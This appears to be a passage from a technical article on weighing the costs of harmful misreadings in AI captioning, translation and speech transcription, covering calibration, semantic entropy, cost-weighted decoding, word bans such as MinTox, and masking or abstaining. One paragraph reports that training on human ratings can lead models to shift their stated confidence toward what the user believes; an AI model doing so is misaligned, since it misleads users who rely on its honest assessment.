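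Figures in a newer paper, *Omnilingual MT* (2026), look more reassuring. It covers 207 languages and four translation systems, including a version of NLLB, and uses a trained classifier instead of word lists. The classifier flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations for every system, and no more than 0.07% of translations from English. NLLB's rate from English was 0.07%, so the low figures do not show that newer systems have improved on it. According to the paper, its test sentences, which professionals wrote to be inoffensive, may not be suited to triggering added toxicity. Costa-jussà and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they translated a set of formal sentences and native speakers confirmed only five offensive words across the languages checked. A test set this mild would also reveal little about how well developers' methods for removing added toxicity work.

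### The probability of a wording and the probability of a meaning

So far, each harmful reading has been a single word with a single probability. A sentence can express the same meaning in many ways, and a language model divides its probability among them. Suppose a translator considers four versions of an Arabic caption:

| Candidate translation | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Attack them" | 0.40 |
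| "Good morning" | 0.25 |
| "Morning, everyone" | 0.20 |
| "Have a good morning" | 0.15 |

The threat is the most probable single wording, but the model gives the three greetings a combined probability of 60%. A program that prints the most probable wording will print "Attack them", even though a greeting is more likely under the model. Adding up the probabilities of the greetings is enough to correct this, without a cost ratio.

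Length also distorts the probability of a wording. If a model gives each token in a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of only about 0.35, even if all the likely alternatives mean the same thing.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a way to measure uncertainty about meaning. The program samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning, with the help of a model that judges whether one statement follows from another. It then calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

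H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the probability that falls in group c. In the caption example, the four wordings have an entropy of about 1.90 bits, while the two meanings have an entropy of 0.97 bits. If all four wordings had been greetings, the entropy over meanings would have been zero, because all the probability would have fallen in one group.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of clinical uses, reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than confidence measures based on individual tokens. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found almost no correlation between the raw entropy of a model's words and how uncertain the model should have been, given the evidence in the test cases.

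When error costs are unequal, the threshold rule requires the probability of the harmful group, which semantic entropy does not provide. The entropy is 0.97 bits whether the chance of a threat is 40% or 60%. It can also be low when the transcript should include the harmful word. If "gun" has a probability of 0.02 in an emergency call, the entropy is only 0.14 bits, which looks like near-certainty, but the transcript should read "gun" when the threshold is 0.01.

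Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) show in *ECUASn* that the best measure of uncertainty depends on the costs the user wants to minimise. When all wrong answers are equally bad, the right measure is one minus the probability of the most likely group of equivalent answers. Entropy is the right measure when the cost instead scores the model's whole set of probabilities. A system that reports the wrong measure for its users' costs can lead them to worse decisions.

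Grouping also cannot expose an error the model repeats in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. The translator in the first section consistently rendered a Gulf Arabic verb for "want" as "father". It might have made the same mistake in every sample, in which case the agreement would have looked like confidence.

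### Why extreme costs need accurate extremes

In the emergency call, a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for printing "gun" was a probability of 0.01. Suppose the model puts the probability of "gun" at 0.005 when it is really 0.02. The transcript will read "gum", with an expected loss of 0.02 × 99 = 1.98. Printing "gun" would have had an expected loss of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so the error in the probability roughly doubled the expected loss.

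That error was only 0.015. With a threshold of 0.5, a model could assign 0.60 when the true probability was 0.75, an error ten times as large, and still choose correctly. Near 0, ratios matter more than differences. The model put the odds of "gun" at about 1 to 199 when they were really 1 to 49, so it was wrong by a factor of four. Small errors also matter near 1 when a false alarm is the worse mistake. With a threshold of 0.99, a model that assigns 0.995 when the true probability is 0.98 prints a harmful word it should have withheld.

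Such errors are hard to discover, because checking a small probability takes many cases. If the model gives "gun" a probability of 0.005 in each of 100 recordings, the expected number of recordings in which the caller said "gun" is 0.5 if the model is right and 2 if the true probability is 0.02. Chance could easily account for a difference that small. With 1,000 recordings, the expected numbers are 5 and 20, which are much easier to tell apart, but someone has to find 1,000 doubtful recordings and establish what each caller said.

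Sampling has the same problem. If a meaning has a probability of 0.02, ten sampled answers will all miss it about 82% of the time. A probability estimated from ten samples cannot fall between 0 and 0.1, so it is of little use with a threshold of 0.01.

### Scoring a system that reports its uncertainty

The best-known measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) applies this measure to the meanings of sampled answers. The method picks the most common meaning in one batch of samples and estimates its probability from a separate batch, because a meaning that was the most common partly by luck would look too probable in the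 batch it was picked from.

Expected calibration error can make a dangerous system look good. If every doubtful word in the emergency calls were like the one above, with a confidence of 0.995 in "gum" and a true probability of 0.98, the error would be 0.015. That is lower than Estienne and colleagues found for any of the twelve combinations of language model and confidence method they tested on trivia questions, where the lowest error was 0.043.

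Other popular measures depend only on the order of the confidence scores. One is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which shows how the error rate changes as a system answers more questions, starting with those it is surest about. If a system reported a quarter of the true probability of "gun" for every recording, the order would not change, and neither would the area. But with a threshold of 0.01, the system would choose wrongly whenever the true probability was between 0.01 and 0.04.

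Estienne and colleagues propose a measure that penalises both faults. It assumes a user who accepts an answer when the stated chance of error is below the fixed cost of rejecting it, and otherwise rejects it. Since a developer seldom knows the cost of rejection, the measure averages the user's losses over all possible values. A setting called n determines how these values are weighted. When n is 0, low rejection costs get the most weight, which suits users for whom a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

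For open-ended questions with n = 0, an answer with a stated chance of error u costs u if it is right and u + ln(1/u) if it is wrong. On average, a system minimises this cost by stating the true chance of error. The formula gives these values, with n = 1 for comparison:

| Stated confidence | Cost if right, n = 0 | Cost if wrong, n = 0 | Cost if wrong, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 1.81 |
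| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.62 | 1.98 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 2.00 |

When n = 1, a wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence is penalized about as much as one given with 0.999, but when n = 0 the penalty keeps rising as the false confidence grows. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 for high-stakes uses.

The choice of measure can change which system looks better. One test gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, 455 trivia questions with hand-checked answers. The model got 5.9% wrong when the prompt told it to state its confidence as a number, and 6.4% wrong when its confidence was taken from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The system with stated confidence was slightly better by error rate, but it had a worse score at n = 0, with 0.50 against 0.21 for token probabilities (lower is better).

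These experiments gave every wrong answer the same penalty, so outputting "gum" instead of "gun" would count the same as outputting "gun" instead of "gum". The general formula allows different penalties for different errors.

### What later training does to calibration

After its initial training on text, a model goes through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The two stages can favour different levels of confidence. Suppose the evidence supports one reading 60% of the time and another 40%, and let a be the probability that the model gives to the first. Text prediction penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. The average penalty is −(0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln(1 − a)), which is smallest when a = 0.6, so this stage favours a probability that matches the evidence. If reinforcement learning gives one point for each right answer, the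 average reward is 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a), or 0.4 + 0.2a. That is largest when a = 1, so the reward favours complete certainty in the first reading.

Experiments broadly support this. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on the small model Qwen3-4B across seven question-answering and reasoning tests. Training on likelihood produced good calibration, while training on reward produced overconfidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why calibration over meanings can emerge from text prediction without developers training for it. The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training data, and only if the model can tell from the question alone how its answers are likely to be distributed. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but does not rule it out.

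A model may already be overconfident before reinforcement learning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested base models on mathematics problems and found that every model had an expected calibration error above 0.3. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers then made the overconfidence worse. Mathematics may violate the theory's condition, since a model often cannot tell what its answer will be until it has worked through the problem.

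Post-trained models also tend to overrate their own answers, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes this to how the answer is presented, because models give the same answer lower confidence when it appears to come from the user. It adds that reinforcement learning from human ratings can lead models to shift their confidence toward whatever the user believes. If a captioning system asked a model whether the word "porn" in a caption it had produced was correct, the model could therefore be overconfident, and it might answer differently if a worried parent asked about the same word.

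Some of the damage is reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong*, further training on example answers after reinforcement learning restored calibration while keeping the gains in performance. However, the tests measured whether answers were right in general, so a developer who wanted to use a threshold of 0.01 for "gun" would still need to check the retrained model on recordings where that word was in doubt.

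## Cost-weighted decoding and banned words

If a translation model's probabilities are reliable, a developer can build the cost ratio into decoding by having the program compare several complete translations and output the one with the lowest expected cost. A cruder approach is to forbid certain words, as Meta does in the translation models that *Seamless* (2023) describes.

### Choosing the translation with the lowest expected cost

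Researchers call the first approach minimum Bayes risk decoding, where "risk" means expected cost. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, trace it to work by Kumar and Byrne on machine translation in 2002. It has three steps:

1. The model samples several candidate outputs.
2. For each candidate, the program works out what printing it would cost if each of the other candidates were the correct one.
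3. It averages those costs, giving likelier candidates more weight, and prints the candidate with the lowest average.

In symbols, the program picks the output y that minimises

expected cost of y = Σ p(y′ | x) × C(y, y′)

Here C(y, y′) is the cost of printing y when y′ is correct. The sum runs over all the candidates, so each one is both a possible output and a possible correct answer.

Suppose the candidates for an Arabic caption are "good morning" with a probability of 0.33, "good morning to you" with 0.22 and "attack them" with 0.45. A program that prints the most likely string will print the threat. Now suppose the program minimizes expected cost instead, where confusing the two greetings has a cost of 0 and confusing a greeting with the threat, in either direction, has a cost of 1. Printing either greeting has an expected cost of 0.45, the probability that the threat is correct. Printing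 the threat has an expected cost of 0.33 + 0.22 = 0.55, the probability that one of the greetings is correct, so the program prints a greeting.

This pools the two greetings without favoring benign output. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026), a speech recognition paper, reports that Kumar and Byrne's method also had its largest advantage over printing the most likely string when several near-equivalent outputs shared a high probability.

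For a second caption, let the probabilities be 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60. Pooling the greetings gives only 0.40, so with equal costs the program still prints the threat. A cost ratio of 9 changes the choice:

| Output | First caption, equal costs | Second caption, equal costs | Second caption, cost ratio 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either greeting | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Attack them" | 0.55 | 0.40 | 3.60 |

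Any cost ratio above 1.5 (0.60 / 0.40) would have been enough. The two greetings tie, and a small cost for confusing them breaks the tie in favour of the more likely one.

Sampling error can lead the program to the wrong choice even if the model is well calibrated. Suppose the threat has a probability of 0.85 and the greetings share the other 0.15. With a cost ratio of 9, the threshold is 0.9, so a greeting is the right choice. A program that draws 32 samples and counts them will print a greeting only if at least four are greetings, and in about 27% of runs there will be fewer. Weighting each distinct candidate by the model's own probability for it reduces this error, but still leaves out any wording that was never sampled.

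The method also takes more computing than generating a single output. Comparing every candidate with every other takes about 1,000 comparisons for 32 candidates and 4,000 for 64, and each may require running another language model. If the cost depends only on whether a candidate is a greeting or a threat, the program can instead classify each candidate once, which takes 32 classifications for 32 candidates.

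### Similarity scores in place of harm costs

A developer worried about false threats would put harm costs in the formula, but researchers have mostly used similarity scores. Common choices are BLEU, which counts the words and phrases two texts share, and learned scores such as BERTScore and COMET. These scores reward a candidate for resembling the other candidates.

Many of these scores are symmetric, meaning that a pair of sentences gets the same score whichever of the two is correct. A symmetric cost cannot make a false threat nine times as bad as a missed one. With two possible meanings, the threshold is always 0.5, so the program prints whichever meaning has the higher total probability.

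Counting shared words can even group sentences with opposite meanings. "I was at home" and "I was not at home" share four words, so they score as nearly interchangeable.

*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) converts each sampled response into a simpler structure, such as a label, a list of answers or a set of stated facts, instead of comparing raw sentences. It then calculates the best structure directly, even if none of the samples contains it. For a question with several answers, the method keeps each answer that appears in at least half of the 20 samples.

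They tested four models. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the average number of wrong or missing answers per question fell from 0.67 under beam search to 0.60. On trivia questions with a single answer, the error rate stayed at about 42%. Translations scored 0.863 on COMET with either method. The gains were largest when the samples disagreed, which is also when a benign bias would matter.

The rule of keeping whatever appears in half of the samples comes from counting a wrong inclusion and an omission equally. If a false statement in a summary counted nine times as much as an omission, the same calculation would keep only the statements found in more than nine tenths of the sampled summaries. Tomov and colleagues also derive the best answer for the F-beta score, which can count omissions more heavily than wrong inclusions or the reverse. But their experiments don't give an error more weight because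 it would hurt someone.

Medical reports show how much the choice of objective matters. In *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) had each of 13 model set-ups write 32 reports for every chest X-ray, then counted how many of the 32 mentioned each of 14 findings. One rule accepted a finding if a majority of the reports mentioned it. Another replaced the majority with the threshold that had given the best macro-F1 on separate development images. F1 counts missed and false findings equally, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the findings, so a rare finding matters as much as a common one.

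On IU-Xray, one of the two X-ray collections, switching from the majority rule to the macro-F1 rule raised macro-F1 by an average of 0.055 but lowered micro-F1, which pools all the findings before scoring, by 0.142. The images and sampled reports were the same, and only the number of votes needed changed. A hospital could set that number by weighing the harm of a missed finding against that of a false one, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this. They warn that the votes measure how often the reports assert a finding, which may differ from the probability that the patient has the condition.

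Turning the chosen findings back into prose can partly undo the selection. When another model wrote reports from them, it sometimes omitted findings, both true and false. A developer who tunes a cost ratio on a list of findings therefore has to check the finished report as well.

*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) tests the worst-case rule in decoding as well. A model replied to students who had made a mistake in mathematics. Because the best teaching strategy for each student was uncertain, the model produced a set of plausible strategies. One rule chose the reply with the highest expected quality, while the worst-case rule chose the reply that did best under the least favourable strategy in the set.

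On a separate scoring model, ordinary sampling scored 0.858, the expected-quality rule 0.892 and the worst-case rule 0.809. The sets were wide, containing about three quarters of all the strategies on average. More than half the time they included giving a generic reply and telling the student the solution. Since these strategies tended to score worst, the worst-case rule optimised for them and produced too many replies of that kind. But it usually beat sampling at writing peer reviews. For a caption, a worst-case rule with a similarly wide set of possible readings might produce a vague caption that fits none of them well.

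Daheim and Gurevych's method lets developers supply their own definition of quality, which could include harm costs. In these experiments, however, a language model scored the text against a list of criteria. None of the systems above penalized false alarms more than misses, so these tests don't show how well a ratio such as 9 works in practice.

### Translating freely, then banning words

Developers of translation software have tried to prevent harm more directly, by removing offensive words that the software added. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), by Meta's translation team, says that a translation system, like a human translator, "should remain faithful to the input text". It should therefore translate an offensive source faithfully and add nothing offensive of its own. The team warned against using its lists of offensive words to suppress toxic language in general, partly because encyclopedia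 articles on sex and anatomy contain many of the same words.

The team also applied the principle to its training data, removing sentence pairs in which one side had at least two more listed words than the other. It kept pairs that were offensive on both sides, because a model that never saw such words could not translate them. In a sample of the unbalanced pairs, many were badly matched, usually because one side had left out the offensive words, and a model trained on such pairs can learn to add them.

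MinTox applies the same principle after training. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, describe four steps:

1. The system translates the sentence with no restrictions.
2. It checks the translation against a list of offensive words. If it finds none, it prints the translation.
3. If it finds one, it checks the source. If the source also contains a listed word, it prints the translation unchanged.
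4. If the source is clean, it repeats the beam search and drops every partial translation that contains the offensive word it found.

The system translated "I'm a stocky girl" into Spanish using a word for "stupid" instead of "stocky". With that word banned, it used "robusta", which is correct. Added toxicity is rare, so most sentences never reach the fourth step and the extra searches add little computation overall.

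ReSeTOX, a slightly older method, changes how the model attends to the text instead of banning words. While a translator writes, it uses stored numbers called keys and values to determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. If a partial translation contains something offensive, ReSeTOX makes one small adjustment to those numbers and then rescores the candidates. The adjustment reduces a combined penalty:

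penalty = α × toxicity + (1 − α) × departure from the model's original probabilities

A larger α removes more offensive words and lets the translation move further from what the model would otherwise have written. The developer chooses this weight, which lies between 0 and 1. The second term measures any change in the wording rather than the harm of losing a real insult, so α does not express a cost ratio. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues add that ReSeTOX has no step that leaves the output alone when the source is offensive.

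García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà report in *ReSeTOX* (2023) that their method cut added toxicity by an average of 57% across 164 languages. It kept 99.5% of the original BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation. But the BLEU figure comes from formal sentences that trigger almost no added toxicity, so it mainly shows that the method barely harms translation quality when there is little toxicity to remove.

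For sentences that triggered added toxicity, the researchers measured how close in meaning each translation was to its source. ReSeTOX kept 95.4% of the original closeness across six languages when it used the word list to detect toxicity. Replacing a wrong insult with the right word should have increased the closeness, so many of the replacements were probably poor translations too.

Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues later ran both methods on the same Meta translator, using formal sentences and the template sentences about people from the earlier measurements of added toxicity:

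| | Formal sentences flagged | BLEU | Template sentences flagged | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.592% | 17.96 | 0.407% | 3.99 |
| ReSeTOX | 0.585% | 16.59 | 0.232% | 3.33 |
| MinTox | 0.033% | 17.29 | 0.030% | 3.73 |

MinTox removed 94% of the flagged words from the formal sentences and 92% from the template sentences, compared with about 1% and 43% for ReSeTOX. It also lowered quality less on both sets. But when García Gilabert and colleagues checked translations of the formal sentences in six languages, every flagged word was harmless, so much of what MinTox removed from that set may have been correct.

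MinTox also worked on translations of speech, removing 83% to 93% of the flagged words from written translations but only 24% to 54% from spoken ones. It did less well on spoken translations because the ban applied to the text, and the later conversion to sound could bring an offensive word back. For written translations from English, BLEU fell only from 22.31 to 22.28. This is weak evidence about the quality of the sentences MinTox changed, because only about one in 200 had been flagged, and the average would barely have moved even if the ban had ruined all of them.

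### Where the checks and the ban fail

The source check tests only whether the source contains any offensive language. If the source contains one mild insult and the translation contains that insult and a much worse one, MinTox leaves the translation unchanged. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues suggest matching each offensive word in the translation to the source word it came from and banning only those without a match, but they left this for future work.

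The check can also be wrong about whether the source is offensive. The No Language Left Behind team tested its word lists on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. The English list caught 71% of the toxic comments. When the team translated the comments, the lists for the other languages caught 23% on average, although the translation may have softened some of them. If the source list misses an insult that the translation renders correctly, MinTox treats the correct word as added and bans it. This counts as a miss because the reader gets a milder sentence than the speaker's.

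The opposite problem occurs when a list includes an innocent word. If the source is clean, MinTox will ban that word even where it is the correct translation. Many insults are also ordinary words, such as the names of animals. Costa-jussà and colleagues also noted in 2022 that most of the lists began as translations of an English one, which can introduce errors.

Word lists also cannot detect a threat made from ordinary words. "Attack them", Facebook's mistranslation of the greeting, contains no profanity, so MinTox would probably have let it through. A cost function based on meaning could have penalised the threat, if the translator had given the greeting enough probability.

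Even a justified ban does not guarantee a good replacement. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues found several kinds of result in Catalan and other languages:

- For "swole women", meaning muscular ones, the system dropped the adjective, so the sentence insulted women in general.
- For "a hearing-impaired girl", it replaced an obscenity with a phrase that roughly means "a girl of the herring".
- For "a hunky grandma", it replaced "idiot" with a word for a female donkey, which is also an insult but was not on the list.
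- For "a redneck mother" in Spanish, it replaced "stupid" with "dishonest".

A word-list detector would count all four as successes. The last one turned an insult into an accusation, which could do more harm if someone believed it.

Some banned words also reappeared. A translator builds words from tokens, and the ban covered only one way of splitting each word. The Catalan word "porqueria" (filth) reappeared because the translator could build it from different tokens. Across languages, this happened in 9.4% of the template sentences that MinTox tried to fix. In Russian, a banned word reappeared with a different grammatical ending.

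The researchers checked the Spanish and Catalan results more closely because these were among their native languages. Of the speech translations that the word list had originally flagged, they found 826 in Spanish and 231 in Catalan that were really toxic. After MinTox, 59 of the Spanish translations and 21 of the Catalan ones still had a listed offensive word, and another 17 and 1, respectively, had one that the list missed. The real reduction was about 91% in Spanish and 90% in Catalan, slightly less than the word list alone would indicate.

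Banning more words lowers output quality further. In a test of speech translation from English, banning the whole list instead of only the detected word cut the share of flagged sentences from 0.176% to 0.080%, but also lowered BLEU from 24.92 to 23.89.

A ban works like an infinite cost for printing a word, because the system won't print it however likely it is to be correct. MinTox's source check makes a ban more reasonable, since an offensive word in the translation of a clean sentence is very likely to be wrong. Without that check, a ban would remove real insults and threats along with the false ones.

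### What a ban does to the remaining probabilities

A ban can also make unlikely outputs much more common. The simplest method, token masking, gives a token zero probability whenever it would complete a forbidden expression. By then the program may already have written words that made sense only as the start of that expression.

A translation program might begin a caption with "Attack" 60% of the time and "Good" 40% of the time. After "Attack", it writes "them" 99% of the time and "the morning" 1% of the time, so the nonsensical "Attack the morning" appears in only 0.6% of captions. If a developer bans "attack them" by masking tokens during sampling, the program still begins with "Attack" 60% of the time but can then only write "the morning", so the nonsense appears in 60% of captions.

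Removing the threat should instead have kept the other outputs' probabilities in their original proportions. The nonsense would then have had a probability of 0.006 / 0.406, or about 1.5%, and the greetings the rest. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) shows that the distortion grows as texts get longer, because each masked token can push the program further into unlikely text.

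Beam search, which MinTox uses, can avoid this mistake because it compares the overall probabilities of partial sentences. A greeting at 0.25 would rank above "Attack the morning" at 0.006, as long as the greeting was still among the five candidates.

Rejection sampling avoids the distortion. The program writes a whole output, discards it if it contains a forbidden expression, and starts again. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that the accepted outputs keep the right proportions, but there is no limit on the number of attempts. According to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), the average number of attempts is 1/G, where G is the probability that an output is acceptable. For the caption, G is 0.406, so two or three attempts are usually enough.

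Long texts can make this impractical. If each token has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, a text of 200 tokens needs about seven attempts. If the chance is 5%, it needs about 28,500 attempts.

An improvement called ASAp records each rejected output and subtracts its probability, so the program cannot write it again. It still starts over after every error and has to find each forbidden output separately. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) presents a faster method that also keeps the exact proportions, by ruling out additional openings as it runs.

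Approximately aligned decoding, a method by Melcer and colleagues, saves more computing by allowing a little distortion. When it finds an error, it subtracts the forbidden output's probability and rechecks the text from the start. If a token's probability has fallen, the method keeps the token with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one. Otherwise, it always keeps the token. It replaces the first token it rejects and continues generating from there.

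In the caption, subtracting the threat lowers the probability of starting with "Attack" from 0.60 to about 0.015. After writing "Attack them", the program therefore keeps "Attack" only about 2.5% of the time and otherwise switches to "Good". The nonsense appears in about 2.1% of captions, close to the correct 1.5% and far below the 60% under token masking.

Melcer and colleagues tested the methods by asking a small model, Mistral 7B, to write short texts without using a particular vowel. Four AI researchers rated 100 texts without knowing which method had produced them. Computing cost is the number of times the program ran the model for each token in the finished text:

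| Method | Quality (1–5) | Followed the spirit of the rule (1–3) | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Token masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| Approximately aligned decoding | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

Token masking produced misspellings, such as "unches" for "inches", and sometimes used Cyrillic letters that look like the banned one. ASAp often reached the limit of 2,000 runs after writing only a few words, which explains its low quality score.

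A vowel ban is an extreme test, since almost every sentence breaks it. The same researchers also stopped a code-writing model from using names that did not exist, an error it made less often. Over the whole benchmark, the larger of two models solved 30.6% of tasks on the first try with no ban, 30.8% with token masking, and 31.6% with either approximately aligned decoding or ASAp. Approximately aligned decoding needed about 2% more computing than no ban, and ASAp about 11% more. Offensive words in translation are also rare, so keeping the proportions nearly right should take little extra computing there.

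The developer can treat a high number of attempts as a sign that the ban has overruled strong evidence. If the model gives a threat a probability of 0.99, rejection sampling will discard about 100 translations before it finds a harmless one. At a cost ratio of 9, the program should have printed the threat. Token masking takes the same time whether the threat had a probability of 0.01 or 0.99, so the developer can't detect the problem from its running time.

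## Leaving a gap, asking, or showing both readings

A ban on certain words forces a translator to write something else, which can also be wrong. When a captioning system can't tell "corn" from "porn", it could instead leave a gap, ask the speaker to repeat the word, or print both words. Each option has drawbacks, which a developer can weigh against the harm of mistaking either word for the other.

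### When a gap costs less than a guess

As before, p is the probability that the harmful reading is true. The benign word has an expected cost of p × C_M, and the harmful word has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Let c be the cost of abstaining, and assume for now that it is the same whichever word the speaker said. Comparing c with the other two costs gives two thresholds:

- Print the benign reading if p is below c / C_M.
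- Print the harmful reading if p is above 1 − c / C_FA.
- Abstain if p is between the two.

Suppose that in the farming video a false alarm costs 9, a miss costs 1 and a gap costs 0.5, because viewers can often guess the missing word. The thresholds are 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 and 1 − 0.5 / 9, or about 0.94. The expected costs look like this:

| Probability of "porn" | Print "corn" | Leave a gap | Print "porn" | Best choice |
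|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 6.30 | "corn" |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.70 | gap |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 | gap |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.27 | "porn" |

If the system couldn't leave a gap, it would print "corn" until the probability of "porn" reached 0.9, even though "porn" is the likelier word above 0.5. Because a gap has such a low cost here, the system leaves one throughout the range from 0.5 to 0.9, so the benign bias disappears and it prints "corn" only when that is the likelier word. If a gap had a cost of 0.7, some of the bias would remain, because the system would still print "corn" between 0.5 and 0.7.

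Leaving a gap is never worthwhile if it costs more than 0.9. When p is 0.9, both words have an expected cost of 0.9, and at any other value of p one of them has a lower expected cost. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, derived the general limit, C_FA × C_M / (C_FA + C_M).

Assigning a cost to abstention this way comes from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gave every error the same cost. If that cost is 1, the system abstains when p is between c and 1 − c, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows. With c = 0.2, it abstains between 0.2 and 0.8. It makes the same decision whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above the upper threshold. Hu's *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) sets out in full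 the later extension to two error costs.

Hu notes that an application may suggest the costs of errors, but that the cost of abstaining is generally unknown. Pietraszek describes a method that doesn't require this cost, for systems that pass doubtful cases to people. The developer sets the share of cases that people have time to check, then looks for the two thresholds that minimize the average cost of the cases the software decides itself. For example, a video service whose editors can check 2% of doubtful words would not have to assign a cost to leaving a gap.

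### What a mask tells the viewer

By default, YouTube's automatic captions show "[ __ ]" in place of potentially inappropriate words, according to the help page *Use automatic captioning*. The setting's stated purpose is to keep such words from appearing by mistake. It applies to uploaded videos, live streams and automatically translated subtitles, but doesn't change the sound or any captions that someone has edited by hand. Channel owners can switch it off.

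The help page describes masking that depends on the word and doesn't mention the software's confidence. With the costs above, masking is the best choice when the word's probability is between 0.5 and 0.94, so masking a word with a probability of 0.99 is too cautious. But that assumes the probabilities are reliable, and those from Amazon's software were not reliable for taboo words in children's videos. On channels like those, masking every taboo word is better than relying on the score.

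A mask can also reveal what it hides. Since it replaces only offensive words, a parent who reads "I love [ __ ]" in a farming video may conclude that the farmer said something obscene. The cost of the mask then depends on what the speaker said. Suppose it costs 3 if the word was "corn" and 0.5 if it was "porn". Its expected cost is 0.5p + 3(1 − p), which is lower than that of printing "corn" only when p is above 0.86, and lower than that of printing "porn" only when p is below 0.92. The range of p in which the mask is worth using shrinks from a width of 0.44 to less than 0.07.

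An "unintelligible" mark avoids most of this problem if the software uses it for every doubtful word, because a reader can't infer anything about the word from it. The reader also learns that the audio was unclear.

Deaf and hard-of-hearing people have also criticised masks for denying caption users words that other viewers can hear. When Instagram introduced automatic captions for Stories in 2021, they replaced swear words with symbols and put a beep over the sound. Limping Chicken's *Frustration as Instagram Stories automatic captions feature censors swear words* (2021) quoted the Deaf accessibility advocate Charlotte Hyde, who wrote, "You can only swear if you don't make your story accessible". In *An Exploration of Captioning Practices and Challenges of Individual Content Creators* (2022), deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers said in interviews that they disliked captions that printed "[Joke]"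 instead of the joke, because they felt they were not being treated equally. Some video makers also wrote "[Swear Word]" for words they had said aloud, to avoid losing advertising income.

Masks can remove meaning as well as offence. The designer Bailey gives the example of two vulgar phrases, one meaning that a situation is disturbing and the other that a job was botched, which both become "This is ****** up" in masked captions. Bailey also read seven swear words aloud to several products. Google Meet, Instagram, Microsoft Teams and Skype masked at least some of the words, while Slack, TikTok and Zoom masked none. The dictation program Dragon Home replaced them with milder words that sounded similar, such as "shipped", "flock" and "tips". Such replacement is a clear example of benign bias, and it is worse than masking for anyone who can't hear the speaker, because nothing in the text shows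 that a word has changed.

There are complaints on the other side too. The subtitling service Amara (2020) says YouTube's mask was a response to users whose captions contained swear words nobody had said, and that it came as a relief to them. Bailey accepts that a false swear word can embarrass a speaker, but would leave any filter off unless the viewer turns it on. The podcaster Ahmed Khalifa objects in particular to making the mask the default, because few people will change the setting.

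The two-threshold rule helps to explain the disagreement. A hearing viewer who sees "[ __ ]" can usually hear "corn", so the gap does them almost no harm, but a deaf viewer loses the word entirely. If the deaf viewer considers a false swear word and a missing one equally bad, with a harm of 1 each, a gap is never worthwhile once its harm exceeds 0.5, and the captions should always print the likelier word. The people who depend most on captions therefore have the least to gain from masks. The case for a mask is much stronger in children's videos, where most of the masked words would have been mistakes, but a better recogniser would serve deaf children better than either masking or printing the likelier word.

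### Asking the speaker

A system that handles live calls can often ask a question instead of leaving a gap. In the earlier emergency call, the caller said "gun" or "gum", and a miss was 99 times as costly as a false alarm. If asking the caller to repeat the word costs 0.2, because of the delay, and always reveals which word was said, the two thresholds are 0.2 / 99, or about 0.002, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

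If "gun" has a probability of 0.05, asking has an expected loss of 0.2, compared with 0.95 for printing "gun" and 4.95 for printing "gum". Asking also avoids the many false warnings that a threshold of 0.01 would produce, because "gun" now appears in the transcript only if the caller has confirmed it or the model gives it a probability of at least 0.8.

The software may also mishear the answer. If it mishears a repeated "gun" as "gum" one time in ten, asking costs an extra 0.05 × 0.1 × 99, or about 0.5. The total of about 0.7 is still less than the cost of printing "gun" without asking. If it mishears the word two times in ten, the total rises to about 1.2, and the system should print "gun" without asking.

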